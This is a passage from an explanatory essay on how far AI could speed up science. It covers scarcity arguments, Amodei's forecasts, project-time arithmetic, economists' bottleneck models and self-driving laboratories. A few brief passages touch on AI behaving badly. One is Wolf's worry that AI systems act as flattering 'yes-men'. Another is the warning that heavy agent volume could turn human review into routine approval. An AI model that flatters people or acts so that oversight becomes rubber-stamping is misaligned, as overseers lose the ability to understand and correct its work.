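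The central claim is still that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace, but the attitude to the limits has shifted since 2025. Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials, not drug discovery, are the bottleneck in medicine, but they call this only the "starting point" of analysis. They want to know what prevents drugs from being tested in computer models and how regulators could work differently. The 2025 essay used driverless cars to illustrate why careful testing takes decades. Kapoor and colleagues now use resistance to these cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, to illustrate how defending the status quo can hold back progress.

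They also focus more on AI that automates AI research, which they had barely mentioned in 2025. Measuring progress towards it is now one of STABL's four research directions, partly because they see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can score and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced.

This makes the position more useful and less absolute. If regulators can redesign trials, the current length of trials is not strong evidence of how long they will take in ten years. But on this account, people have to change the institutions, and a more autonomous AI would not do it for them. Forecasting the pace of medical research would then require forecasting regulatory reform, which neither the 2025 essay nor its successor does.

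### Four things that stay scarce

DeBardeleben avoids the dispute about how good AI will become by assuming that it will be better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. He argues that as reasoning becomes plentiful, the shortages move elsewhere, and he calls this change the scarcity inversion.

| What becomes scarce | What it determines | What AI reasoning can add | What has to come from elsewhere |
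|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which questions and proposals get further attention | Rankings by plausibility, cost and likely information | A decision about what the research is for |
| Physical access | Which proposals anyone can test | Simulations that rule out weak candidates | The measurement itself |
| Validation | Which claims the evidence supports | Analysis, error-checking, clear records | Independent evidence |
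| Institutional choice | Whether to act, invest or accept a risk, and who answers for it | An assessment of the risk | The authority to accept it |

He illustrates them with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Teams of AI agents generate ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit the instrument schedule. Researchers then have to tie the measurements to calibration records and processing history before anyone can declare success. The project leader may still have to choose between the candidate that would teach the most and the one that an urgent mission needs. Doubling the number of agents would produce twenty thousand compositions but still only two measurements, unless the extra reasoning also freed instrument time.

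More reasoning can bring diminishing returns even before any experiment is run. DeBardeleben cites a system, built by Pal and colleagues, that generated hypotheses by linking concepts in a graph for as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, though it kept finding new links among the concepts it had. At that point an experiment may be more useful than another round of reasoning. This is a small piece of evidence for Kelly's side, but it comes from only one system, and a better one might range further. DeBardeleben also worries that all the projects in a programme could look plausible yet rest on the same mistake, so he would reserve some facility time for experiments that could expose it.

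DeBardeleben accepts that abundant AI reasoning should make selection and validation easier, and rests his case on the measurements and authority that inference cannot supply. This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges, because it reduces his four scarcities to roughly two, authority and contact with the physical world. Once AI can rank proposals well, the hard part of selection is deciding what the research is for, which is an institutional choice. Validation is likewise slow mainly when there is too little evidence for even a good AI analyst to settle the question, and the remedy is another measurement.

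A measurement is indispensable only where existing knowledge can't predict its outcome with enough confidence. Nobody has to drop a particular stone to know how it will fall, because theory predicts it well enough. A more capable AI would therefore need fewer measurements. DeBardeleben acknowledges that validated simulations can eliminate many candidates, but he adds that their reliability comes from earlier real-world data. AlphaFold's reliability also comes from such data.

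DeBardeleben bases his argument about authority on accountability. Scientists who misuse a dangerous facility can lose their jobs or careers, so they have a personal reason to take care. Training may make an AI agent behave well, but today's agents have no future at stake in the same way. DeBardeleben calls this difference the accountability asymmetry and gives it as his reason for keeping responsibility with a named person or body.

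This argument is convincing about who must be responsible, but less so about speed. A laboratory director can take responsibility for a whole class of safe experiments in advance, and DeBardeleben himself would give agents more freedom as evidence of their reliability grows. Accountability causes delay mainly when the stakes are high enough that the responsible person wants to understand a decision before approving it. Agents may make thousands of decisions between checks, and DeBardeleben cites a warning by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that this volume can turn review into routine approval. An institution could go faster by letting that happen, but someone would then be answering for work they had not understood.

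DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his conclusion that facilities and public authority will become more valuable suits his employer. He is just as clear that a national laboratory has no special advantage in work that needs only public information and a computer, a less welcome conclusion for Los Alamos.

### If machines could do all the physical work too

DeBardeleben assumes an AI that has mastered only computer work. An AI with full physical autonomy could also build, run and repair laboratories, which would reduce the shortage of physical access he describes to limits on energy, materials and construction time. The main exceptions would be unique materials and events, since building more telescopes later can't recover a missed observation of a rare event.

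If the AI were independent enough, Kelly could no longer cite the collider or most of the missing data as limits, but he could still cite the cell's metabolism and every other process that has to finish before anyone can learn the result. Outside biology he might have few such examples, since a materials laboratory that never closed and never ran short of instruments could work through most of its questions quickly.

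Machines that could refit a factory would weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case about diffusion, because they would remove some of the work that makes adoption slow. They would not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments on people or DeBardeleben's argument about authority. A robot that administers an untested drug perfectly does not make the drug safer, and it cannot consent for the patient. Physical autonomy could even lengthen the wait for trials, because laboratories producing ten times as many promising drugs would compete for the same volunteers.

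The argument from social costs holds up best as machines improve, but people could undo it by changing their rules. Kelly's argument applies to fewer cases, but changing the law would not remove the limit it describes. If a government waived every restriction on a drug meant to extend life, researchers would still have to wait for the first volunteers to grow old before they knew whether it worked, unless a quicker measurement could reliably stand in for survival.

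## The intermediate view that limits bind at first and loosen later

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets out the most detailed position between the two camps. Amodei argues that experiments, missing data and institutions would hold back even a brilliant AI at first, but that the AI would gradually find ways around them. For example, a drug that slowed ageing would be much easier to test if a blood marker reliably tracked how fast a person was ageing. He guesses that such a marker may be the most important missing step towards doubling the human lifespan, and he expects AI to help find it.

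Anthropic sells AI, so Amodei gains if people expect it to do a lot of good. He acknowledges in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. He worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, and his arguments about biology are the most detailed.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's forecasts start from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could do anything that a person working remotely can do on a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It could complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would, asking questions when necessary. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design new ones for itself. Its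 owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams.

Such an AI would have nearly complete cognitive autonomy, but its physical autonomy would depend on the equipment it had access to. In a laboratory without robots, it would tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. The definition does not include authority to approve anything.

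In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still called it likely if progress continued for another year or two.

### How much more intelligence would help

Economists ask how much one more worker or acre would add to output if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants to ask the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence.

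This leads him to reject two extremes. One is that superintelligent AI would transform the world within days. The other is that data and social habits already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might eventually get around it |
|---|---|---|
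| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Cell experiments that answer questions which now require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between their theories | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity | Tools that measure or change one part of a complicated system precisely, though these would not help with the three bodies |
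| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Better-run trials, or places that allow trials with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No way around |

The limit in the three-body example is stricter than it looks, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days. Human constraints are more flexible, although Amodei assumes that an AI with good values would not break the law to escape them.

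He expects AI to run into these limits at first and then increasingly to find ways around them, though they never fully disappear. He also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will matter less to the rest of science than people imagine, because a smarter AI would still have to wait for the same cells to grow.

Amodei calls the speed and order of this change the key question, but he gives no general schedule for it. This makes the view hard to test, because it is consistent with either slow or fast progress in the first few years.

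### The compressed 21st century

For biology, he predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the present pace, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This progress would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He first claims that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes in living organisms, and optogenetics, which makes a nerve cell fire when light shines on it. These tools make many later experiments more informative because they let researchers change or observe one thing in a system where thousands of others are happening at once.

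Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lucky searching. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts that few people believed in, so money was probably not the main constraint. He also thinks many could have come years earlier. By his account, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He believes that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue many at once.

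The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but experiments did not show that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. Biologists therefore spent much of those 25 years finding out what the sequences did, and a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had little evidence to work with. The repeated success of some scientists also has another explanation. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money, students and instruments, which help them make another.

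If AI made these discoveries ten times as often, overall progress might not speed up tenfold. Suppose the discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its current pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei would answer that the discoveries drive more than half of progress and that better tools speed up the rest as well, since he believes everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

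A discovery can take years to lead to a treatment. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, more than a decade after the discovery. Amodei expects trials to go faster when a drug works very well, so he thinks trial delays are compatible with his forecast.

### Why not a century in a year?

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be at least as fast on average. He reasons that any single line of research needs a minimum time to finish, however many others run in parallel.

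Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of animal experiments, each taking six months and depending on the one before. The work takes two years whether laboratories are developing one such treatment or ten thousand. After one year none is ready, but ten years is enough for five generations of treatments, each building on the last. Amodei describes this as an unavoidable constant delay, but one that still allows a massive number of projects to run in parallel. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. But to fit a century of progress into a year, researchers would have to get a great deal right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and expensive facilities.

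Most of the acceleration Amodei predicts would therefore come from running far more projects at once, each somewhat faster than today's. These projects would need animals, instruments and eventually patients, and he does not estimate how many. He concedes in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone being able to confirm it by then.

### The objection that the limits would loosen faster

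Some readers thought the forecast far too cautious. Amodei imagines millions of AIs somewhat better than the best people and follows them for up to ten years, but these readers objected that the AIs would presumably build much better ones in that time. Amodei argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns once other things are scarce. One reader replied that AIs could put more thought into each bottleneck than our whole civilisation has ever put into any subject, and asked how anyone could be confident they would find no way around it.

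Nobody can be, since no problem has ever received that much attention. But the reply is more persuasive about a laboratory procedure that is slow only because few people have tried to improve it than about a wait that cannot be shortened, such as waiting to see whether patients survive for five years.

Another reader argued against Amodei from his own premise that a few tools can cut through the complexity of biology. If so, other tools might speed up experiments in every field. The reader suggested molecular machines or, for anyone who doubts that these are possible, humanlike robots, which might make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. Each improvement would then help produce the next, and science would keep speeding up.

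This is a good objection to a steady tenfold pace, but such a pace also fits poorly with Amodei's own view that the limits loosen over time. His figure makes more sense as an average. Suppose science ran at twice its present speed for the first two years after powerful AI arrived, and its speed then doubled every two years. Ten years would bring 124 years of progress at today's pace, more than half of it in the last two years. A slow start would therefore be weak evidence about the decade as a whole.

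Readers also suspected that the forecast partly reflected what Amodei wanted. He advises people who find the essay tame to "touch grass", and adds that tame is good, because society probably could not absorb much faster change without extreme turbulence. This is a reason to want a tenfold acceleration but not evidence that AI would produce one.

### The objection that tenfold is too much

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that the AIs would be geniuses. Fast Feed's *Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf just challenged Anthropic CEO's vision* summarises his argument that today's systems are more likely to produce "a country of yes-men on servers", because academic success and scientific genius require different ways of thinking.

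This doubt is hard to maintain about mathematics after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. The doubt is more serious in biology, and Amodei shares a little of it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 90% chance of reaching the country of geniuses within ten years. He was almost certain about tasks that a computer can check but less sure about tasks that are hard to verify, and one of his examples of the latter was a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. His biological forecast depends on many discoveries of that kind.

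Niko McCarty, a writer at the science publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks Amodei gives too little attention to laboratory work. His essay *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. For example, biologists can't reliably predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a particular plant gene. They have to insert the gene and see, and just preparing the DNA and getting it into cells can take a week. McCarty thinks experiments must become much faster and produce better data before decades of progress can fit into a few years.

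He also recounts how Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, spent six months investigating why a project in his laboratory kept failing. A chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To replace the people in that laboratory, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

A powerful AI could, however, work on some of McCarty's remedies. Laboratories could replace their usual bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. They could also find cheaper ways to make DNA, whose price fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents but has not fallen since 2020. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about how much of this work must come before the rapid progress than about whether the limits can loosen. If building better tools took the first five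 years, a 5-to-10-year forecast could easily become a 10-to-15-year one.

The evidence for the tenfold figure remains thin. It is Amodei's guess, based on his experience and a handful of famous discoveries, and McCarty offers no alternative figure. To make a better estimate, someone would need to list important discoveries, chosen without regard to how they came about, and judge whether researchers were waiting for an idea or a measurement in each case.

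### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei has kept his forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI and still expected a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years (between 2031 and 2036). The 2024 essay gave the same dates, assuming powerful AI arrived early.

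He has become more explicit about what happens after a discovery. He told Patel that someone has to manufacture a new drug, take it through regulation and get it to everyone who needs it. Even the COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach people widely, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented. He expected AI's benefits to spread faster than those of any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

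Amodei acts on this belief when he buys computing power for Anthropic. The company has to order it a year or two before using it, and he said that expecting the revenue even one year too early could bankrupt the company. He therefore buys less than he would if he expected powerful AI to pay off immediately. These purchases are better evidence that he believes in a delay than anything in the essays, though they concern the sale of AI rather than the pace of science.

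Amodei had already suggested in 2024 that AI could help improve clinical trials, but he now also asks more of governments. In June 2026 he warned that, without reforms, AI "will simply jam or overload" a regulatory process that typically takes seven to eight years. He wanted drug agencies to start setting standards for when they would accept computer simulations and surrogate endpoints, the quick measurements that stand in for slow outcomes. His medical forecast now depends more on these agencies, because only they can decide whether to accept the simulations AI can supply.

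By September, Amodei was asking companies and governments to impose a new limit by slowing the improvement of AI's capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risks. He did not say how much the slowdown would delay the cures.

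The promised cures have not begun to arrive. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Amodei's admission that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". This does not count against the prediction of a compressed 21st century, which applies only after powerful AI exists.

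## How much one slow step can hold back the rest

Under Amodei's tenfold acceleration, a three-year project would have to finish in 3.6 months. The waits that nobody can shorten would have to add up to less than that.

### The arithmetic of a single project

Suppose the steps of a project happen one after another. Some of the time is compressible, meaning that a faster or better organised researcher could shorten it, and the rest is irreducible. If AI speeds up the compressible part, the project takes:

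total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + irreducible time

A 36-month project might include 12 months that can't be shortened, perhaps because animals have to age. An AI that does the other 24 months of work twice as fast as people would finish the project in 24 months. One that works ten times as fast would need 14.4 months, and one that works a hundred times as fast would need 12.24. Even an infinitely fast AI would need 12, so no AI can speed up the project more than threefold as long as those 12 months stay in it. The maximum speedup for any project is its original length divided by the time that can't be shortened.

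This ceiling applies to how long one project takes, not to how many projects a laboratory finishes in a year. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist taking half a day per experiment would have needed 344 days, or about 40 times as long. But much of that speedup came from handling 16 samples at once, so it would have been much smaller if each experiment had depended on the result of the one before.

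### A 36-month project in 3.6 months

Hebenstreit and colleagues used the same formula in August 2025 to estimate how far AI could speed up biomedical research. To find realistic speed-ups, they did a scoping review, a broad literature survey that is less strict than a systematic review. They found 20 figures in 16 publications from about five years up to March 2025. Most were either below 3 times or very high (above 10 times for laboratory work and above 50 times for cognitive work). The researchers used the low group as a guide to current AI, which they assumed doubles the speed of everything. For a future AI that needs little or no supervision, they assumed speed-ups of 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work.

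The high figures are weak evidence about whole projects. Only three publications support the figure of 100, and they report how long AI systems took to write an encyclopaedia-style article, run a standard analysis of gene activity, and complete a research cycle entirely on a computer. One of the figures for physical work is a PhD student's report of repeating years of work in a week. Another comes from a company that runs experiments for remote customers. It claims to produce data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but only to halve the time to publication, from about two years to one.

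The study then applied its assumptions to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including 3 months of biological processes that cannot be shortened. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive work at today's speed** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
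| **Cognitive work 2 times faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Cognitive work 100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, cognitive work takes about a week, the laboratory work that can be sped up takes 11 days, and biology still takes 3 months. Biology's share of the project's total time rises from 8% to 83%.

The 3 months of biology are an assumption rather than a measurement, and the tenfold result depends far more on them than on the assumed speed-ups. If both speed-ups were half as large, the project would take 4.2 months and still go almost nine times faster. If biology took 6 of the 12 laboratory months instead of 3, the project would go only 5.6 times faster.

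The study also counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work, so it assumes that AI speeds them up a hundredfold. An ethics committee that now takes 138 days would have to answer in a day and a half. In the eight real projects that the study examined, these two tasks took about 16 of the 72 months on average. If they still took that long and everything else took no time, the projects would go about four and a half times faster. The actual limit is somewhat higher, because researchers spent part of those 16 months revising their papers, which AI could speed up.

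### What eight researchers rejected

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked the eight researchers who supplied those timelines to imagine that everyone involved in research, including ethics committees and journal editors, had the future AI. The researchers then judged whether the assumed speed-ups would have been realistic in their own projects.

All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same of hypothesis generation, and seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. They were much more optimistic about ethics approval, where six of seven thought a 100-fold speed-up was plausible or too cautious.

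Their doubts about design and hypotheses would make little difference to the total time. Those two tasks took about eight months of the average project, so speeding them up 10 times instead of 100 would add only about three weeks. Running the experiments took 20 months, so speeding that up 5 times instead of 25 would add more than three months.

The researchers also rated twelve possible limits on acceleration. The only one that all eight rated at least moderate was the scientific community's ability to absorb, check and build on so many new findings. Four called it major and two crucial. They disagreed about biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial, one minor and one insignificant.

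Eight people are far too few to show what biomedical researchers in general believe, and the study calls the survey exploratory. The participants saw a summary of published speed-ups before answering, which may have influenced them. They answered in 2025, so their doubts about AI's ability to design experiments concern a technology that has since improved a great deal. One of them expected to be wrong about most of the estimates.

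### When one input cannot replace another

Economists have a more general version of the formula, in which the gain from adding more of one input depends on how well the inputs can replace one another.

Suppose research needs two equally important inputs, analysis and experiments, and that both inputs and the output start at 1. AI then multiplies the analysis while the number of experiments stays the same. The table shows the resulting output under four assumptions.

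| How the inputs combine | Analysis × 10 | Analysis × 100 | Analysis without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other (ordinary average) | 5.5 | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| They replace each other fairly well (geometric mean) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| They replace each other poorly (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Neither can replace the other (the smaller of the two) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

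With the harmonic mean, output is 2 ÷ (1/analysis + 1/experiments). If both start at 1 and only analysis grows, 1/analysis shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, double its starting value. The serial formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the same limit for a project in which half the time can't be reduced.

A number often written θ (theta) describes how well the inputs replace each other. It is 1 for the ordinary average, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. Output has a ceiling only when θ is negative, and the ceiling is very sensitive to θ. For two equal inputs, the ceiling is 2 when θ is −1, 4 when θ is −0.5, and 32 when θ is −0.2.

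### How many tasks AI must take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model of research on this idea. In it, a research team has a fixed budget and a list of tasks. Machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and θ.

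About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, progress speeds up only 2.25 times. Unlimited machine output alone would make progress 1.5 times faster. The team could also move its machine budget to labour and get 1.5 times as much human work, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and things like telescopes and buildings account for the other half, even infinitely intelligent AI speeds up progress only 1.44 times.

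Automating more of the human tasks makes a much bigger difference. With infinitely productive machines, the ceiling rises to 4 times if they take over a quarter of what human researchers now do, 9 times for half, and 225 times for nine tenths. A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of today's human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If θ is −0.5 instead, that share falls to about 30%.

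Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses and concludes that it would bring a tenfold acceleration only if the geniuses could do most research tasks. That acceleration remains possible, because such an AI, directing laboratory robots, may well be able to do more than half of the tasks in many fields. In pure mathematics it may be able to do nearly all of them.

θ is the model's least certain parameter. Jones relies partly on a study he co-wrote in 2019, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. But that study measured how the contributions of team members combine, and a mediocre co-author may not hold back a brilliant one the way a shortage of experiments holds back an AI.

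Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The matrix example is good evidence that one superb tool does not transform a field, but weaker evidence about what an AI that also chose the hypotheses could do.

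Bottlenecks can also occur at more than one level. Even if AI made cancer research ten times faster, people who no longer died of cancer would still be at risk of heart disease and dementia. Benjamin Jones therefore expects overall health, like the overall economy, to depend more on slow-moving fields than on fast-moving ones. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would require rapid progress against many diseases.

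### If AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by contrast, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls, if it has enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more and more of that work or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, which means growth can continue without more of it. He proves that under his assumptions the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. People may keep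 doing some supplementary work without slowing growth.

Even if every bottleneck were automated, computing power would still limit how fast progress could be. In Restrepo's model of science, the long-run growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of computing power divided by a number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If that number were 2 and computing power grew by 30% a year, technology would improve by 15% a year. The growth rate of technology would keep rising indefinitely only if the growth rate of computing power did too.

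Restrepo and Benjamin Jones reach different conclusions mainly because Jones considers what happens while some tasks still need people, and Restrepo considers what happens once no essential task does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) connects the two cases with a model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop this process.

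None of this resolves irreducible time, because waiting for a mouse to age is not work that a computer could take over. Restrepo also leaves out the need for permission, since he assumes a computer could do anything a person does. His result is therefore best read as describing how far full autonomy could remove labour shortages.

### What if the steps themselves change?

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of steps. In them, AI can speed up a step or take it over from a person, but the step remains. Supporters of the fast forecast reply that a truly autonomous researcher would ask whether the step is needed.

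Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that their study excludes this possibility. They left out replacing biological experiments with computer models and using AI to select fewer experiments, because the effects are hard to predict. They add that such changes could shorten the 3 months that dominate their fastest case.

In the 36-month example, suppose the 12 irreducible months consist of two six-month animal experiments. If an AI ten times faster than people finds that one of them is unnecessary, the project takes 8.4 months. An AI a hundred times faster that runs both experiments takes 12.24 months. Dropping one slow step saves more time here than a further tenfold increase in speed, and it raises the maximum possible speedup from three times to six.

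One of the eight researchers in the survey gave an example of such an unnecessary step, saying the team had spent 12 months of experiments trying to optimise the wrong thing. A better choice at the start would have saved that year. The same researcher doubted that an AI with only human-level judgement would have chosen better, and warned that a robot laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

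The most developed version of the reply concerns AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AIs could improve AI software faster and faster without extra hardware, even though researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Economists' estimates of θ from other industries would limit the acceleration to somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Forethought, a research organisation, gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling:

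- **Reorganisation.** Labour and equipment replace each other better in the long run than in the short run, possibly because firms find new ways of working that suit what they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of years.
- **Extrapolation.** The estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold. An AI workforce could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter ones.
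- **Cheaper experiments.** As algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers may also be able to learn from smaller ones.
- **Several routes to the goal.** A chain fails at its weakest link, but if there are several ways to improve AI, only the best one has to work.

The past decade offers some support for the point about smaller experiments. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so researchers could run fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithms kept improving. But a similarly titled analysis of ten years of data from four leading AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was inconclusive because its result depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments at the largest scale. Forethought itself gave only a 10–40% chance that software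 would improve a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware.

These arguments apply less well outside computing, because making an experiment on ageing smaller doesn't make it faster. In medicine, having several routes helps only if one avoids the slow experiment and still gives a reliable answer. The argument about extrapolation still applies, because nobody has measured θ in any science with thousands of times more thinking available than today.

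Incentives also favour changing the slow steps. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises a growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. He argues that in practice people have strong reasons to aim innovation at whatever is holding up the rest. This must be partly right, since a drug company that could replace a two-year study would earn a great deal. But companies have had this incentive for decades, and it does not guarantee that a replacement exists.

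AI may also save time by joining steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. It can then make sense to give AI a step that people do better, because handing the work to a person would break the chain. For example, a robot that is slower than a technician could still shorten a project if it keeps working after the technician goes home.

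New tools can also add tasks. Benjamin Jones reports economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computers radically improved some tasks in particle physics, yet the share of important tasks done by people stayed high because the computers created new work for them. An AI that proposes a hundred times as many drug candidates might likewise create a new step, in which someone chooses which ones to test in animals.

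### How to tell whether the list is changing

The serial formula can be used to test whether a slow step has been removed. Suppose a certain type of project used to take 36 months, 12 of them spent on steps that could not be sped up. If similar projects start finishing in six months, somebody must have removed or replaced a slow step, because speeding up the other steps could not bring the total below 12 months. Reports that AI completed one task a hundred times faster would not be evidence of this, because that could happen with all the slow steps still in place.

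Measuring how much of each project is spent waiting would help too. If AI only speeds up the existing steps, waiting should take up a growing share of each project, as it does in Hebenstreit and colleagues' example. If the whole project gets much shorter and that share hardly rises, the waits themselves are shrinking. This comparison would require reliable records of where the time went before and after AI, including how many experiments each finding required. The eight researchers gave only estimates from memory.

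Finishing a project sooner is weak evidence of faster science if the conclusions are less reliable. Researchers could check this by taking a random sample of projects in which AI skipped an experiment, running that experiment, and seeing how often the result changes the conclusion. If it rarely does, the experiment was usually unnecessary, at least for projects of that type.

Even AI research, where experiments are easiest to record, lacks much of this evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that there are no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how strongly they would limit progress. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks to measure this. One of his examples, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. Marking each step is a good way to measure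 how many of the existing steps an AI can do, but it would penalise an AI that reached the right result without some of them. Examiners could instead mark only the final answer, but in medicine they might have to run the slow experiment to find out what the right answer is.

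## Whether AI can run and build its own laboratories

In Hebenstreit and colleagues' example, people spend 9 of the 36 months on laboratory work, such as preparing samples and running instruments. How much of that time AI could save depends on how much physical work it can do on its own. It might run existing laboratories without waiting for people, and eventually build more of them.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

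A self-driving laboratory repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Software proposes a batch of experiments aimed at a goal that an instrument can measure, such as the amount of protein in a sample.
2. A checking program rejects any experiment the machines cannot perform and turns the rest into instructions.
3. Robots measure out the ingredients, mix them, and heat or incubate the samples.
4. Instruments measure the results.
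5. The software analyses the measurements and uses them to choose the next batch.

People choose the goal and connect the machines before the cycle starts. King notes that a laboratory assembled from five instruments may need five software interfaces and custom code to link them. Once the laboratory is running, a technician still loads plates, opens packages and replaces the disposable tips that robots use to dispense liquid. Unusual samples also need attention, because settings that suit a watery liquid may fail with a thick one.

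A fault that a person would correct without thinking can stop the whole cycle. Many robot arms repeat fixed movements and rely on every object being exactly where the programmer expected. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) staged three typical failures: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped glass vial. To recover, they let an operator steer the arm from a workstation, using a 3D mouse and a camera on the robot's wrist. The operator avoids a trip to the laboratory and possible exposure to hazards, but the experiment still has to wait until an operator is free.

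### Adam and the A-Lab

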